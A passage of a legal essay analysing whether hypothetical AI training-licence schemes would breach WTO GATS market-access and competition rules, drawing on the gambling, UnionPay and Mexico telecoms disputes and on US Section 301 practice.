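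The gambling case is a good example for the critics. USTR insists that the United States never meant to open its gambling market, but the panel found that promise in a general entry for recreational services. The government's private intent did not protect it, and it had to offer other promises to withdraw that one.

A panel would probably still find that "data processing" includes AI services, because the term is so generic. The critics have a better argument about large training runs, because the scale of the computation is both new and the source of the danger. But accepting that argument would exempt the licence from the promise even if the licence had nothing to do with safety. If the promise applies, the government can still defend the licence on safety grounds under the exceptions. Scholars already assess AI-specific rules in this way. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with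 GATS and TBT (2024)*, a study of the EU's AI Act, finds that the Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with the EU's commitments.

### Foreign owners and foreign customers

GATS protects the services and service suppliers of other members. A subsidiary counts as foreign if foreigners own more than half of it or can appoint most of its directors. If Version B turned away three foreign-owned developers and four domestic ones, only the treatment of the three foreign-owned developers could support a complaint. A domestic developer with a better safety record than any of those three would have no claim under the treaty, even if a foreign investor held 20% of its shares. It might still benefit, because a government that lost the case would probably lift the cap for everyone.

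A foreign government could challenge the cap even if all the refused applicants were domestic, because it need not prove lost trade and could argue that the law would keep out its companies in future. It would have no grounds to challenge the refusal of a domestic company under a law that did not affect foreign suppliers.

A licence might also forbid its holder from serving customers abroad. The GATS definition of trade includes supply from one member's territory into another's, so such a ban seems to fall within the treaty. But the treaty's main duties protect foreign suppliers, and a hospital in Japan that loses access to an American model is a customer. The GATT expressly prohibits most restrictions on exporting goods, but GATS has no equivalent rule for services. An export ban on AI services could therefore fall within the treaty without breaching any of its main obligations, even if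 it was aimed at a single country.

Some foreign companies could still have a claim. Under the American order against Anthropic, a foreign software company operating in the United States could have lost access to the models its product was built on while its American rivals kept theirs. This didn't happen because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. If the order had worked as written, it could have breached the American promise of equal treatment in computer services, unless the security exception excused it.

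A foreign-owned developer based in the licensing country could instead invoke mode 3 if the government stopped it from exporting. Mode 3 protects it as a foreign supplier with a commercial presence, but it is unsettled whether that protection includes a right to serve customers in other countries.

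## Whether a licence is a limit on the number of suppliers

If the country that requires the training licence has promised market access in a service that includes training AI models, and its schedule lists no limitations, Article XVI of GATS forbids it to keep certain kinds of limit in that service. Version B seems to break this rule on its face, because it allows only five licence holders. The other three versions contain no number, and lawyers disagree about how far the rule applies to such laws.

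### The listed limits

The WTO treaty lists six kinds of measure that a member may not use in a sector it has opened, unless its schedule reserves them. Four are limits on quantity: the number of suppliers, the value of their transactions or assets, the number of service operations or amount of output, and the number of people employed. The other two restrict a company's legal form and foreign ownership.

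The limit on the number of suppliers matters most for a licence. Subparagraph (a) of Article XVI:2 covers this limit in any of four forms: "numerical quotas, monopolies, exclusive service suppliers or the requirements of an economic needs test". A quota sets a maximum number of suppliers, and a monopoly allows only one. Exclusive service suppliers are a small group that the state authorises and substantially prevents from competing with one another. Under an economic needs test, a government admits a new supplier only if the market needs one. A town council applies such a test if it refuses a restaurant licence because the town already has enough restaurants.

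Article XVI probably forbids only the measures on its list. The panel in the American gambling case held this, and the WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001), which members adopted to help governments write their schedules, also treat the list as exhaustive. The Appellate Body did not decide the point. A complainant therefore has to show that the law is one of the listed limits, not just that the licence reduced competition.

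On the usual view, a limit on the number of suppliers can breach the market access rule without being discriminatory. Pauwelyn, in *Rien ne Va Plus?*, compares a country that allows ten new banks, whatever their nationality, with one that allows five foreign banks and any number of domestic ones. The limit of ten, like Version B, breaches only the market access rule, while the limit of five foreign banks also breaches the promise of equal treatment. A limit also counts if it applies in only one part of the country, so a Californian cap of five would be open to challenge even if every other state licensed all twelve applicants.

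Juan Marchetti and Petros Mavroidis reject the usual view and argue that Article XVI covers only discriminatory limits. If they are right, Version B is lawful so long as the regulator chooses its five licence holders without favouring domestic companies. Tans, who discusses their argument in *The interaction between domestic regulation, market access, national treatment and scheduled commitments*, thinks it worth considering because the treaty text is unclear. But the guidelines expressly tell members to list quotas "whether or not such measures are discriminatory", and a panel would probably follow them.

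A government defending Version B could better argue that the law doesn't limit the supply of AI services. The seven refused companies may still train smaller models, or train large ones abroad, and sell access to them. The complainant would reply that producing a service counts as supplying it, so the cap does limit suppliers. It could also cite the gambling panel, which found that a promise on a sector covers every service within it. If training large models is one of those services, five licences are a quota on it, even if the rest of the sector is unrestricted. The United States didn't separately challenge the panel's finding on appeal, so the Appellate Body has not ruled on it.

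### Whether computation is an input

Subparagraph (c) forbids limits on "the total number of service operations or on the total quantity of service output". A service operation here means one supply of the service, such as a bet or a bank transfer, not an arithmetic operation of the kind counted in a compute threshold. A footnote excludes from this ban measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services". The treaty doesn't define "inputs", and no tribunal seems to have applied the footnote to computing.

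In ordinary usage, an input is something a supplier uses to make what it sells, as an airline uses fuel. By that definition, computation is an input for a developer that trains a model and sells access to it, just as electricity is. If a government allowed each developer 10^27 operations a year, it would be limiting an input, and subparagraph (c) wouldn't apply no matter how much the rule reduced the developer's output. But a cloud company that rents out computers sells the computation itself, so a ceiling on the total amount it may rent out is a limit on output.

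The complainant can help bring training under GATS by treating it as a stage in producing a service, but this also makes the training run look like an input, which takes it outside subparagraph (c).

The footnote doesn't take Version B out of subparagraph (a), because it is attached only to (c). The negotiators evidently knew how to exempt inputs but didn't do so in (a), the rule on the number of suppliers. Even without the footnote, Version B would be hard to challenge under (c), since the five licence holders may carry out as many large runs as they like. The footnote matters more for Version D, under which the number of large runs is zero.

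A government that wanted to slow AI development might therefore face less legal risk if it capped each company's computation rather than the number of companies. The cap would have to apply to the developers who use the computation, because a limit on what cloud companies may sell would again conflict with subparagraph (c).

### The gambling case

Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country, had built an internet gambling industry as part of its plan for economic development. Many of the customers were in the United States, where taking their bets online was a crime. Jay Cohen, an American who ran a sports betting site from Antigua, went to prison under the 1961 Wire Act. The Act sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone in the betting business who uses a wire communication facility to send bets across state or national borders.

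Antigua took the case to the WTO and at first challenged what it called a "total prohibition" on gambling from abroad. The panel told it to identify particular laws. By the end of the appeal, three federal laws remained in dispute: the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act. None of them stated a numerical limit, and none distinguished on its face between American and foreign companies.

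The United States relied on the words "in the form of numerical quotas". It argued that members had agreed to remove only a few precisely defined limits, and that a ban without a number was not one of them. Antigua could still have challenged the ban as discriminatory or under the rules on domestic regulation. The panel thought the US reading absurd, because a government could then ban all foreign services and escape Article XVI by leaving out the figure.

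The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the ban was a quota of zero. Its report, the WTO's *United States* (2005), reaches that conclusion in several steps:

- Subparagraph (a) concerns limits on the *number* of suppliers, so its subject is quantity.
- The word "form" is ambiguous, since it can mean the way a thing exists or the way it shows itself.
- GATS defines monopolies and exclusive suppliers as those that a state establishes "formally or in effect", and an economic needs test has no fixed form. The other items on the list therefore don't suggest a strict rule about wording.
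- "Numerical" can describe something that has the characteristics of a number, and zero has them.
- Negotiators' guidelines from 1993 gave nationality requirements as an example of a forbidden limit and described them as "equivalent to zero quota".

The obvious objection is that subparagraph (a) doesn't mention bans. The panel answered that a government that wanted to ban a service would not have opened the sector, so the drafters had no reason to provide for bans. The Appellate Body found this persuasive.

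The United States also lost under subparagraph (c). The panel had relied partly on commas that appear in the French and Spanish texts but not in the English one. The Appellate Body found all three versions ambiguous and relied instead on the limits' shared quantitative character. It pointed out that if a law had to name a number of units, a limit expressed as a percentage or as "a majority" would not be covered.

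The WTO report also contains two statements helpful to a government that licenses training runs. The judges denied that they were replacing "in the form of" with "that have the effect of". They also declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative measures. So they held that a ban on a service is a quota, but not that every law that reduces the number of suppliers is one.

A law can breach Article XVI even if it has no protectionist purpose. Congress passed the Wire Act decades before anyone could gamble on the internet, and Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, see no sign that it was a disguised trade restriction. The American reasons for the ban mattered only when the United States pleaded an exception. Likewise, sincere concern about AI safety would not stop Version B from being a quota.

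### Whether a ban is a quota

Donald Regan, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the Appellate Body was wrong to treat a ban as a quota. In *A Gambling Paradox* (2007), he separates a ban on foreign suppliers from an "origin-neutral" ban, which applies to all suppliers. A ban on foreign suppliers is plain discrimination, and GATS deals with it under the promise of equal treatment. He thinks an origin-neutral ban is not a quota.

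Regan's main argument is that a quota is quantitative because officials have to count to apply it, while a ban is a judgement about quality, namely that nobody should supply the service. He imagines a commission that may license up to five online gambling companies. Even after it has found an applicant honest and solvent, it cannot decide until it has counted the licences it has already granted. If the law bans online gambling, the commission can refuse each applicant without knowing anything about the others.

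Regan supports this with the reasons for forbidding quotas. When a government lets in some companies and keeps out others that are just as good, local companies are likely to do best, if only because they know the market. A quota also usually lacks a justification, since a service safe enough for five suppliers to offer is normally safe enough for a qualified sixth. Neither concern arises if nobody may supply the service. Regan doesn't accept the Appellate Body's other evidence either. The example in the 1993 guidelines was a nationality requirement, which excludes only foreigners. The argument that a government planning a ban would never have opened the sector depends on reading the promise as forbidding bans, which is the point in dispute.

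This is the strongest criticism of the ruling on bans, but it does not help Version B, which is almost identical to Regan's five-licence example. Adding a sixth AI company, as safe as the other five, could create too much risk, but only because of the number of companies. A regulator might be able to supervise only five companies properly, or might fear that more competitors would race each other and cut corners. Regan reports a similar point from Rob Howse, another trade lawyer, who suggested that a state might license a few betting shops because a complete ban would drive betting underground. Regan accepts that this may be a reason to think the rule against quotas is too broad, but he still treats such a cap as a quota, which the government must defend under the exceptions.

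Version D is a harder case for Regan than it first appears. Nobody may train a large model until the regulator is satisfied, so the regulator doesn't need to count suppliers, and the pause looks like an origin-neutral ban. But companies that trained large models before the law took effect may go on selling them. Regan says that a law freezing the number of suppliers at the number in business on the day it passed would surely be a quota, though it names no figure. If the relevant service is selling access to large models, Version D comes close to that law, although a newcomer could still train a model abroad and sell it in the country. The argument that Version D is not a quota would be stronger if the pause also covered the sale of existing models, but the law would then be more restrictive.

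### Quantity and quality

Pauwelyn would also have decided the gambling case for the United States, but he draws the line differently. In his account, Article XVI deals with maximum limits on quantity. Rules about the quality of a service or the ability of a supplier are domestic regulation, which a state may adopt freely as long as they are not discriminatory or needlessly burdensome. His practical test is whether the supplier can do anything to get in. Once ten banks have filled a quota of ten, an eleventh can do nothing, but a bank that lacks the minimum capital for a licence can, in theory, raise it.

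He worries that the Appellate Body's reasoning would treat ordinary regulation as a quota. A driving test reduces the number of taxi drivers by excluding people who fail it. If that effect were enough to make a rule a quota, most licensing rules in open sectors would already be unlawful unless an exception applied, and WTO members would have had little reason to go on negotiating separate rules on domestic regulation. He treats the American law as a technical standard requiring gambling to take place face to face.

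Regan thinks this worry is exaggerated. He says the test sets no number of taxi drivers, whereas a ban on online gambling sets the number of suppliers at zero. He thinks the Appellate Body was right to look past the wording of a law to what it amounts to, and he would do the same with a rule that licensed the top 10% of applicants in each round or one driver for every 1,000 residents.

The WTO guidelines support both writers on licensing criteria. The guidelines treat the quantitative limits in Article XVI as maximum limits and exclude minimum requirements, such as a minimum amount of capital. Under the guidelines, a government need not list conditions such as financial soundness as limits on market access if they apply to everyone equally. A licensing procedure still falls under Article XVI if it contains one of the limits listed there, such as an economic needs test.

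The guidelines also discourage members from scheduling licences that officials grant at their discretion, because the right to supply is then uncertain. Version D is a licence of this kind, as is any version in which the regulator need only be "satisfied". But the guidelines don't equate an uncertain right with a quota, and the two are different.

The GATS scheduling guidelines are not binding. Their introduction says they should not be treated as a legal interpretation of GATS, and in the gambling case the Appellate Body used the 1993 version only as a record of the negotiations, to resolve ambiguity in the treaty text. Still, the 1993 version drew the same line between maximum limits and minimum requirements. Governments had that version when they wrote the schedules a panel would apply, so the panel would have good reason to give it weight.

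Irwin and Weiler accept the Appellate Body's reading of Article XVI but accuse it of a "textual fetish and a policy phobia". They point out that the GATT is more lenient toward a comparable law on goods, because a complainant would have to show that it discriminated against imports. They also think the facts of the gambling case would have allowed a decision based on discrimination. Their criticism matters for Version D, because a panel that worked mainly from dictionaries would ask whether a pause has the characteristics of a number. It would learn more by asking what harm the rule on quotas is meant to prevent, and whether a pause that binds every company causes that harm.

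Tans thinks the two sides are closer than their dispute suggests, which seems right for licences. They agree that a cap of five suppliers is a quota, and under either side's test an ordinary competence requirement is not. They disagree about whether a complete ban is a quota.

### One supplier and no quota

The closest ruling to Version C concerns a market with a single supplier. Soon after China joined the WTO in 2001, its government set up China UnionPay, a company jointly owned by about 80 Chinese banks, to process card payments between banks. *China* (Hoekman and Meagher, 2014) describes how the state then required bank cards for use in the Chinese currency to carry UnionPay's logo, and every cash machine and shop terminal to accept its cards. Visa and MasterCard could put their names on the same cards, but mostly for spending abroad.

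The United States complained in 2010 that China had made UnionPay a monopoly. China had opened card payment services to foreign companies that set up in the country, so the question was whether its rules limited the number of suppliers. According to the contents of its report, *China* (2012), the WTO panel examined the claim that UnionPay was the sole supplier by going through fifteen official documents one at a time. It then considered them together, including the technical and economic barriers they might create.

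The panel found no general rule that made UnionPay the only supplier. According to Hoekman and Meagher, all but one of the market access claims failed because China had placed no explicit limit on the entry of foreign companies. They are uncomfortable with this result because UnionPay was plainly the only supplier in practice. However, the logo and terminal rules broke China's promise of equal treatment because they gave a domestic company a competitive advantage.

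The exception concerned certain payments in Chinese currency, which had to go through UnionPay when a customer used a mainland card in Hong Kong or Macao, or a card from either place on the mainland. According to a WTO summary published by the financial news site Finextra, the panel found that this made UnionPay a monopoly supplier, in breach of subparagraph (a). It found no monopoly where the rules helped UnionPay to dominate but did not reserve the work for it.

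Neither government appealed, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the reasoning. But the case makes it harder to attack Version C as a quota. If a single supplier with heavy state support was not enough, four suppliers that happen to be able to afford the licence are unlikely to be. Hoekman and Meagher also explain that payment networks tend towards one or a few suppliers without any law, because a card becomes more useful as more people and shops use it. A panel faced with four AI companies would similarly have to ask how many there would have been without the licence, and frontier AI was already concentrated.

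### The four versions compared

None of these writers or tribunals considered an AI licence, so the results in this table are inferences from their tests. These results assume that the licensing country has opened the service and that the regulator treats domestic and foreign applicants alike.

| Reading | Version A: criteria, no cap | Version B: five licences | Version C: costly criteria | Version D: no licence until safe |
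|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appellate Body, in the WTO report | Not a quota | Quota | Probably not a quota | Probably a quota of zero |
| Regan | Not a quota | Quota | Not a quota | Not a quota, unless it freezes the number of sellers |
| Pauwelyn | Not a quota | Quota | Not a quota | Probably domestic regulation |
| Irwin and Weiler | Not a quota | Quota | Probably not a quota | Probably a quota of zero |
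| WTO guidelines | Not a quota | Quota | Not a quota | Unclear |
| Marchetti and Mavroidis, as Tans reports them | Outside Article XVI | Outside Article XVI | Outside Article XVI | Outside Article XVI |

The result for Version D depends on whether a company can do anything to obtain a licence. If it can qualify by supplying its own test results, the rule is a requirement like the bank's minimum capital. If the regulator is waiting for a scientific advance that no applicant can deliver, the law looks like a maximum limit under that part of Pauwelyn's test. He would probably still class it with bans on asbestos or cocaine, which he regards as domestic regulation. A panel that followed the Appellate Body would be more likely to call it a quota of zero while it is in force.

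Version C is lawful under Article XVI on almost every reading. This seems to make the rule easy to evade, because a government that wanted only four developers could drop the cap and raise the cost of compliance until eight companies gave up.

The two laws still differ in how an excluded company can get in. In the worked example, the fifth applicant's profits were too small to cover the cost of a licence. Under Version C it can get in by growing, whereas under Version B a sixth company stays out until one of the five loses its licence, no matter how much it grows or how safe it is. Version C can still be challenged on other grounds, including discrimination and the rule against needlessly burdensome licensing.

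The complainant's best hope would be to find a number hidden in the criteria. Small changes in the drafting of Version C could put one there:

- The law requires applicants to have completed a run above 10^26 operations before the law took effect. The group of possible licence holders can then never grow, and no effort by a newcomer can change that. This is close to Regan's example of a law that freezes the number of suppliers.
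- The regulator scores all twelve applicants for safety and licenses the best third. That gives four licences this year, and officials must compare applicants with each other to apply it.
- The regulator may refuse a licence if existing developers already meet the country's demand for AI. This is an economic needs test, which Article XVI names, so no number is necessary.
- The regulator raises the cost of compliance whenever a fifth company is about to qualify. No single decision sets a number, but the practice keeps it at four.

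A rule that lets the regulator refuse a safe applicant because another developer would make the race more dangerous is also open to challenge. Regan considers a law that tells officials to license some companies, "but not too many". He would look at what the officials do, and if they turn companies away for reasons unrelated to the applicants' own qualifications, he thinks the practice almost certainly amounts to one of the forms that subparagraph (a) forbids. Safety arguments about racing, or about how many developers a regulator can watch, are unrelated to an applicant's qualifications. A government that relies on them has to justify a quota even if its law states no number.

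The complainant might also argue that the four companies left under Version C are exclusive service suppliers, because the definition includes suppliers that a state establishes "in effect". But the definition applies only if the state also substantially prevents competition among the four, and a costly licence doesn't obviously do that.

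## Rules that name competition: exclusive suppliers and competition chapters

How hard the remaining companies compete makes no difference under the quota rule. Some other trade rules mention competition, and a complainant that cannot find a hidden numerical limit in Version C might turn to them. GATS has two such rules, in Articles VIII and IX. A set of telecommunications commitments contains a stricter one, and many free trade agreements have a chapter on competition.

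### Whether the licence holders still compete

Article VIII of the WTO treaty deals with monopolies, and its fifth paragraph extends the same rules to exclusive service suppliers. Suppliers are exclusive if the state authorises a small group of them, "formally or in effect", and substantially prevents competition among them.

Version B openly meets the first condition, since five is a small number. Under Version C, the complainant would have to argue that the state established the four survivors "in effect". *Dealing with Monopolies and State Enterprises* (Mattoo 1997), a working paper written while Mattoo was on the WTO's staff, warns against reading those words too widely. If a government were responsible whenever it failed to stop a monopoly from forming, almost every monopoly would count as the state's work. Mattoo suggests asking whether the monopoly would have existed without any government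 involvement. In the worked example, the state is plainly responsible, because the cost of the licence drives out eight applicants. State responsibility would be harder to prove in the real market, which had only a handful of frontier developers before anyone proposed a licence.

The count also depends on how a panel defines the market. Mattoo gives the example of a company with the exclusive right to run a port. It is a monopolist if the market is that one port, but perhaps not if ships can easily use another nearby. Similarly, five licence holders are a small group if the market is large models trained inside the country, but less clearly so if customers are just as happy with models trained abroad.

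The second condition is much harder to meet because it concerns competition among the licence holders. Version B keeps seven companies out, but the five licence holders can still undercut each other's prices and rush to release better models. Mattoo describes the category as oligopolies that behave virtually like monopolies, which does not fit five companies competing with each other.

A safety licence could come with conditions that suppress competition, though, because one reason for licensing is to slow the race between developers. Suppose the law let the five holders start a larger training run only when all five agreed that it was safe. Each company would have a veto over its rivals' next product. They could still compete on price and on what they built with existing models, so a panel would have to decide whether the veto prevented competition "substantially". A law that gave each holder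 the same yearly allowance of computation would restrict them less, since a company with better methods could still pull ahead. If the law made the five train one shared model and divide the customers between them, they would almost certainly be exclusive service suppliers. A duty to share research on safety failures clearly would not make them exclusive service suppliers.

Whether Article VIII applies also depends on who prevents competition. A slowdown that the developers agreed among themselves would be a matter for competition law, but Article VIII could apply if the government wrote the agreed pace into their licences.

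The following results are inferences from the treaty text and from Mattoo's reading of it.

| Law | Small number authorised by the state | Competition among them prevented | Exclusive suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | No, if all twelve qualify | No | No |
| Version B | Yes | Not by the cap alone | No |
| Version C | Arguably, "in effect" | Not by the cost alone | No |
| Version D | Nobody gets a licence, but the few sellers of existing large models might count | Partly, since none of them may train a larger one | Doubtful |
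| Version B or C with an agreed pace | Yes, or arguably | Depends how much rivalry is left | Possible |
| Version B or C with one shared model | Yes, or arguably | Yes | Probable |

### What Articles VIII and IX require

Article VIII does not forbid exclusive suppliers. As Mattoo explains, the WTO's rules on monopolies create no general duty to change the structure of a market, and their main purpose is not economic efficiency. They exist to stop a monopoly from undermining the trade promises that its government has made. (Creating exclusive suppliers in a sector the country has opened may still breach the quota rule, which names them.)

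If the five licence holders do end up with one shared model, the government would have to ensure that they treated all foreign countries alike when selling access to it and respected the country's specific commitments. If they sold access to Japanese software companies in the country but refused to sell it to Brazilian ones on the same terms, the government could be liable for the private companies' decision. Mattoo gives the example of a telephone monopoly that charges foreign phone companies different prices for the same connection.

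The government must also prevent abuse in neighbouring markets that the country has opened to foreign suppliers. For example, a licence holder that also sells software for reading medical scans might cut off a foreign rival from the model the rival depends on.

A government that grants exclusive rights in a sector it has opened must notify the WTO at least three months in advance and negotiate over compensation. These duties apply only to the supply of the exclusive service. Mattoo points out that Article VIII does not cover what a monopoly buys, so the holders of the shared model could buy all their computing from domestic companies without breaching the article.

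By 1997 Mattoo thought the article had limited relevance, because governments were abolishing pure monopolies in telecommunications and similar industries, and the dominant companies that remained faced just enough competition to fall outside it. He wanted WTO members to strengthen the article and widen its scope, but they have not done so. Versions B and C fall into the gap he described.

Article IX covers the business practices of other service suppliers. In it, WTO members "recognize" that such practices may restrain competition and so restrict trade. If one government asks another for talks about a practice, the other must consider the request sympathetically, hold talks aimed at ending the practice and share public information, but it doesn't have to end the practice. China could use Article IX to ask for talks about how five American licence holders behave, but hardly about the cap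 itself, which is the government's own act.

### Mexico's telephone rates

The WTO has come closest to a competition ruling in *Mexico — Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services* (2004), a case about phone calls. When someone in the United States called Mexico, the American phone company paid a Mexican one to carry the call over the last stretch. Mexican rules let the company with the most outgoing calls, the former state monopoly Telmex, negotiate that price, and every other Mexican company had to charge it. The rules also divided incoming calls among the Mexican companies in proportion to the outgoing calls each one sent.

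Mexico had accepted the Reference Paper, a short set of rules on basic telecommunications that many WTO members added to their schedules in the late 1990s. Those members promised to maintain "appropriate measures" to prevent major suppliers from engaging in anti-competitive practices. A major supplier is one that can materially affect price and supply, either because it controls facilities that others need or because of its position in the market. The panel found that Telmex was a major supplier, that the uniform price amounted to price-fixing and that sharing out the calls divided up the market.

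Mexico replied that the companies were only obeying the law, and that conduct required by law cannot be an anti-competitive practice. In some countries' own courts, a company that follows a specific statute can be immune from competition law, because the legislature that passes competition law may also make exceptions to it. The panel held that this defence doesn't work between countries, because a state cannot use its domestic law to get out of an international obligation. Mexico had promised to prevent these practices but was requiring them. It did not appeal the ruling.

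If a country had made the same promise about AI, an agreement among developers on the pace of development would be hard to defend. Competition laws generally treat an agreement among rivals to limit output much like an agreement on price, and a licence requiring the agreement would not excuse it. But the WTO has no text like the Reference Paper for computer services or research. The Reference Paper covers basic telecommunications and binds only the members that adopted it. It was a response to former monopolies that owned the only network reaching most homes, and no AI developer owns anything quite like that.

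Even with such a promise, Version B would be hard to attack on the panel's reasoning. The panel condemned the Mexican companies' practice of charging the same price. Five licence holders who compete with each other have not acted together, so the only restriction is the legislature's. WTO members could write a reference paper for AI, since GATS lets them add commitments of this kind to their schedules, but it would reach Version B only if it covered the state's own limits on entry as well as the conduct of companies.

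### Competition chapters in free trade agreements

Many free trade agreements go further than the WTO and include a chapter on competition. For example, the UK government's *Chapter 18* (2022), from the agreement with New Zealand, requires each country to have the usual competition law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers, all of which are things that companies do. The law must apply to every commercial activity, whatever the nationality or ownership of the enterprise, so the requirement covers state-owned companies but not the passing of a licensing statute, which is not a commercial activity.

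Most of the remaining articles are about enforcement. Competition authorities must be operationally independent, must not discriminate by nationality and must give companies a fair hearing. A New Zealand developer must be able to sue in Britain, on the same terms as a British one, if a breach of competition law harms its business. It could use that right if the five licence holders secretly agreed to keep it from getting computing power, but not against an Act of Parliament that capped the licences at five.

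The chapter also lets each country exempt activities from its competition law, provided the exemptions are "transparent, established in its law, and based on public policy grounds". The cap in Version B would not need an exemption, because the companies have agreed nothing. An agreement between the companies on the pace of development probably would. Britain could exempt it in a statute that stated the safety purpose, and the chapter would not require Britain to prove that the exemption was necessary. A private understanding between ministers and developers would be neither transparent nor established in law, even if its purpose was the same. Washington's unpublished arrangements of 2026 would fail the same two conditions if the United States were bound by a chapter like this one.

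Enforcement between the two governments is weak. If New Zealand objects to something, Britain must consult and give New Zealand's concerns "full and sympathetic consideration", the wording of GATS Article IX. The chapter rules out formal dispute settlement, as do the competition chapters of the main Pacific trade pact (the CPTPP) and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada.

Governments can use a panel to enforce another CPTPP chapter, on state-owned enterprises and designated monopolies. It forbids certain monopolies from discriminating against other members' companies. But it defines a monopoly as the *sole* provider or purchaser of something in a market, so a single national AI project run by a consortium might qualify, but five separate licence holders would not.

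### State restrictions as market distortions

The trade lawyer Shanker Singham and the antitrust lawyer Alden Abbott think trade policy should deal with the restrictions that these chapters leave out, which they call anti-competitive market distortions. *Shanker Singham Written Testimony*, submitted to the House Judiciary Committee in December 2025, defines these as domestic policies that weaken property rights, reduce rivalry at home or limit exposure to foreign competition. The policies need not be protectionist, and Singham's examples include distortions that sectoral regulation creates by accident.

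Licensing laws fit this definition easily. Singham's list includes regulatory requirements that raise fixed costs for new entrants, as Version C does. He accepts that safety measures are consistent with competitive markets if they are "proportionate and non-discriminatory", but says that well-meant rules become anti-competitive when their cost deters entry or innovation. Nearly every safety rule costs something, so most of the argument would be about whether the rule is proportionate.

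A hypothetical treaty clause might forbid any measure that substantially reduces competition unless it is a proportionate and non-discriminatory way of protecting the public. Version B would need a justification under this clause, as it does under the quota rule. Version C would need one too, although it is lawful under the quota rule on almost every reading. A panel would look at how many companies the law had driven out and would have no reason to search the text for a number. Version C might fare worse than Version B because it leaves fewer companies in the market. Version A would probably pass if its criteria did not cost much more than the danger warranted.

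Singham supports the theory with an economic model that scores countries on property rights, domestic competition and international competition, then relates the scores to income per person. He reports that the original version accounted for roughly 90% of the differences in income between countries, with an average error of about 4%. Rich countries do tend to have secure property and open markets, but that is weak evidence of what a single licensing law would cost. The model also measures only income. A licence that prevented a disaster would appear as a cost, because the disaster would never be in the data.

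Singham also argues that mistaken intervention does more harm in innovative markets than mistaken inaction, and he criticises rules adopted without evidence of harm. This reasoning makes sense for ordinary competition enforcement, where a regulator that waits too long can usually still act. But supporters of a training licence worry about irreversible harms, and if they are right about the danger, waiting for evidence of harm is the worse mistake.

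The main objection is that a clause like this would turn ordinary regulation into a trade offence. Clinical trial requirements leave the drug market to companies that can afford the trials. Building codes and bank capital rules also raise fixed costs. A foreign government could challenge any of these rules and make the regulating country prove that its rule was proportionate. Defenders would point to the exception for safety, but a panel of trade lawyers would then decide how much competition to give up for safety, a decision most countries leave to their parliaments.

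People also disagree about what counts as a distortion. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on the largest online platforms to open their markets to rivals. Singham thinks advance rules like these are likely to be distortions themselves. If a competition law can distort competition, then what counts as a distortion depends heavily on what kind of market the person using the term wants.

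### The American barriers report and Section 301

The United States government already uses a similar idea in its annual report on foreign trade barriers, which USTR (2026) sent to Congress and the president on 31 March. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report*, USTR defines barriers broadly as government policies or practices that "distort or undermine fair competition". A measure can therefore appear in the report without breaching any treaty.

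According to St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, the report lists the EU's AI Act as a barrier, as the previous year's did, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions, such as Japan's subsidies for domestic AI capacity. She also counts nine jurisdictions whose digital competition laws appear in it, including Japan and the UK. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the report. The group's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* call the document a value judgment about which public policies matter, which is similar to the objection to Singham's theory.

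American complaints about the AI Act mostly concern cost. The Act requires no licence to train a model, but it puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites an estimate that twelve developers have probably crossed that threshold, seven of them American and one European. The imbalance largely reflects who builds big models, since Nagrath also reports that one index recorded 40 foundation models from the United States and three from Europe. A threshold that is the same for every company is not discriminatory on its face.

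Nagrath has a better point about fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. On Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion, that would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year its whole AI business was projected to bring in. But the 7% rate is for banned uses of AI, and the maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told USTR that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost major American technology companies over $100 million a year, or are likely to.

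A listing in the report has no legal consequences of its own, but Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows USTR to investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The grounds include breaches of a trade agreement and practices that are "unreasonable" or discriminatory and burden or restrict American commerce. Under the statute, a practice can be unreasonable without violating any of the United States' international rights. The statute's examples include a government's tolerating systematic anti-competitive activity by companies that shuts out American goods or services.

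In November 2026 USTR (2026) used the "unreasonable" ground against 14 economies, including the EU, for excess capacity in manufacturing. It defined excess capacity as production that government policy keeps persistently above what market conditions would support (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations*, 2026). The proposed tariffs run from 15% for the EU to 35% for Vietnam, with a hearing on 25 January 2027. USTR proposed them about eight months after opening the investigations in March, and the law allows twelve (Cassidy Levy Kent, *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries*, 2026).

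The same reasoning would work against a training licence. If the EU adopted Version B and refused an American developer, USTR could say that government policy was holding the number of developers below what the market would support. USTR would not have to show that the EU had opened AI training to foreigners, or that a cap is a quota. It could consider the safety purpose, but no outside tribunal would make it do so before the tariffs began, and the tariffs could fall on unrelated goods such as cars or wine.

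Tariffs of this kind may themselves break WTO rules. A panel found in 2020 that Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods did, but the United States blocked the ruling by appealing it.

So far the threats have concerned other digital laws. In July Trump said the government was opening an investigation of the EU over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In November Politico reported that USTR was preparing to investigate digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia. *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's report on the story, names the DMA among the targets and does not mention the AI Act. A licence that kept an American company from training at all would be a larger grievance than the DMA or the AI Act, and the EU would have to deal with tariffs well before any WTO panel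 ruled on the cap.

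## Licence conditions without a numerical limit

Unlike an American tariff under Section 301, a WTO ruling against Version A or Version C requires a breach of a treaty rule, and either version is unlikely to breach the quota rule. A panel in a dispute over Argentina's financial rules considered that the quota rule doesn't cover measures that limit numbers only indirectly, which fairly describes Version C. That leaves the complainant mainly with Article VI of GATS, on domestic regulation.

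### What Article VI requires

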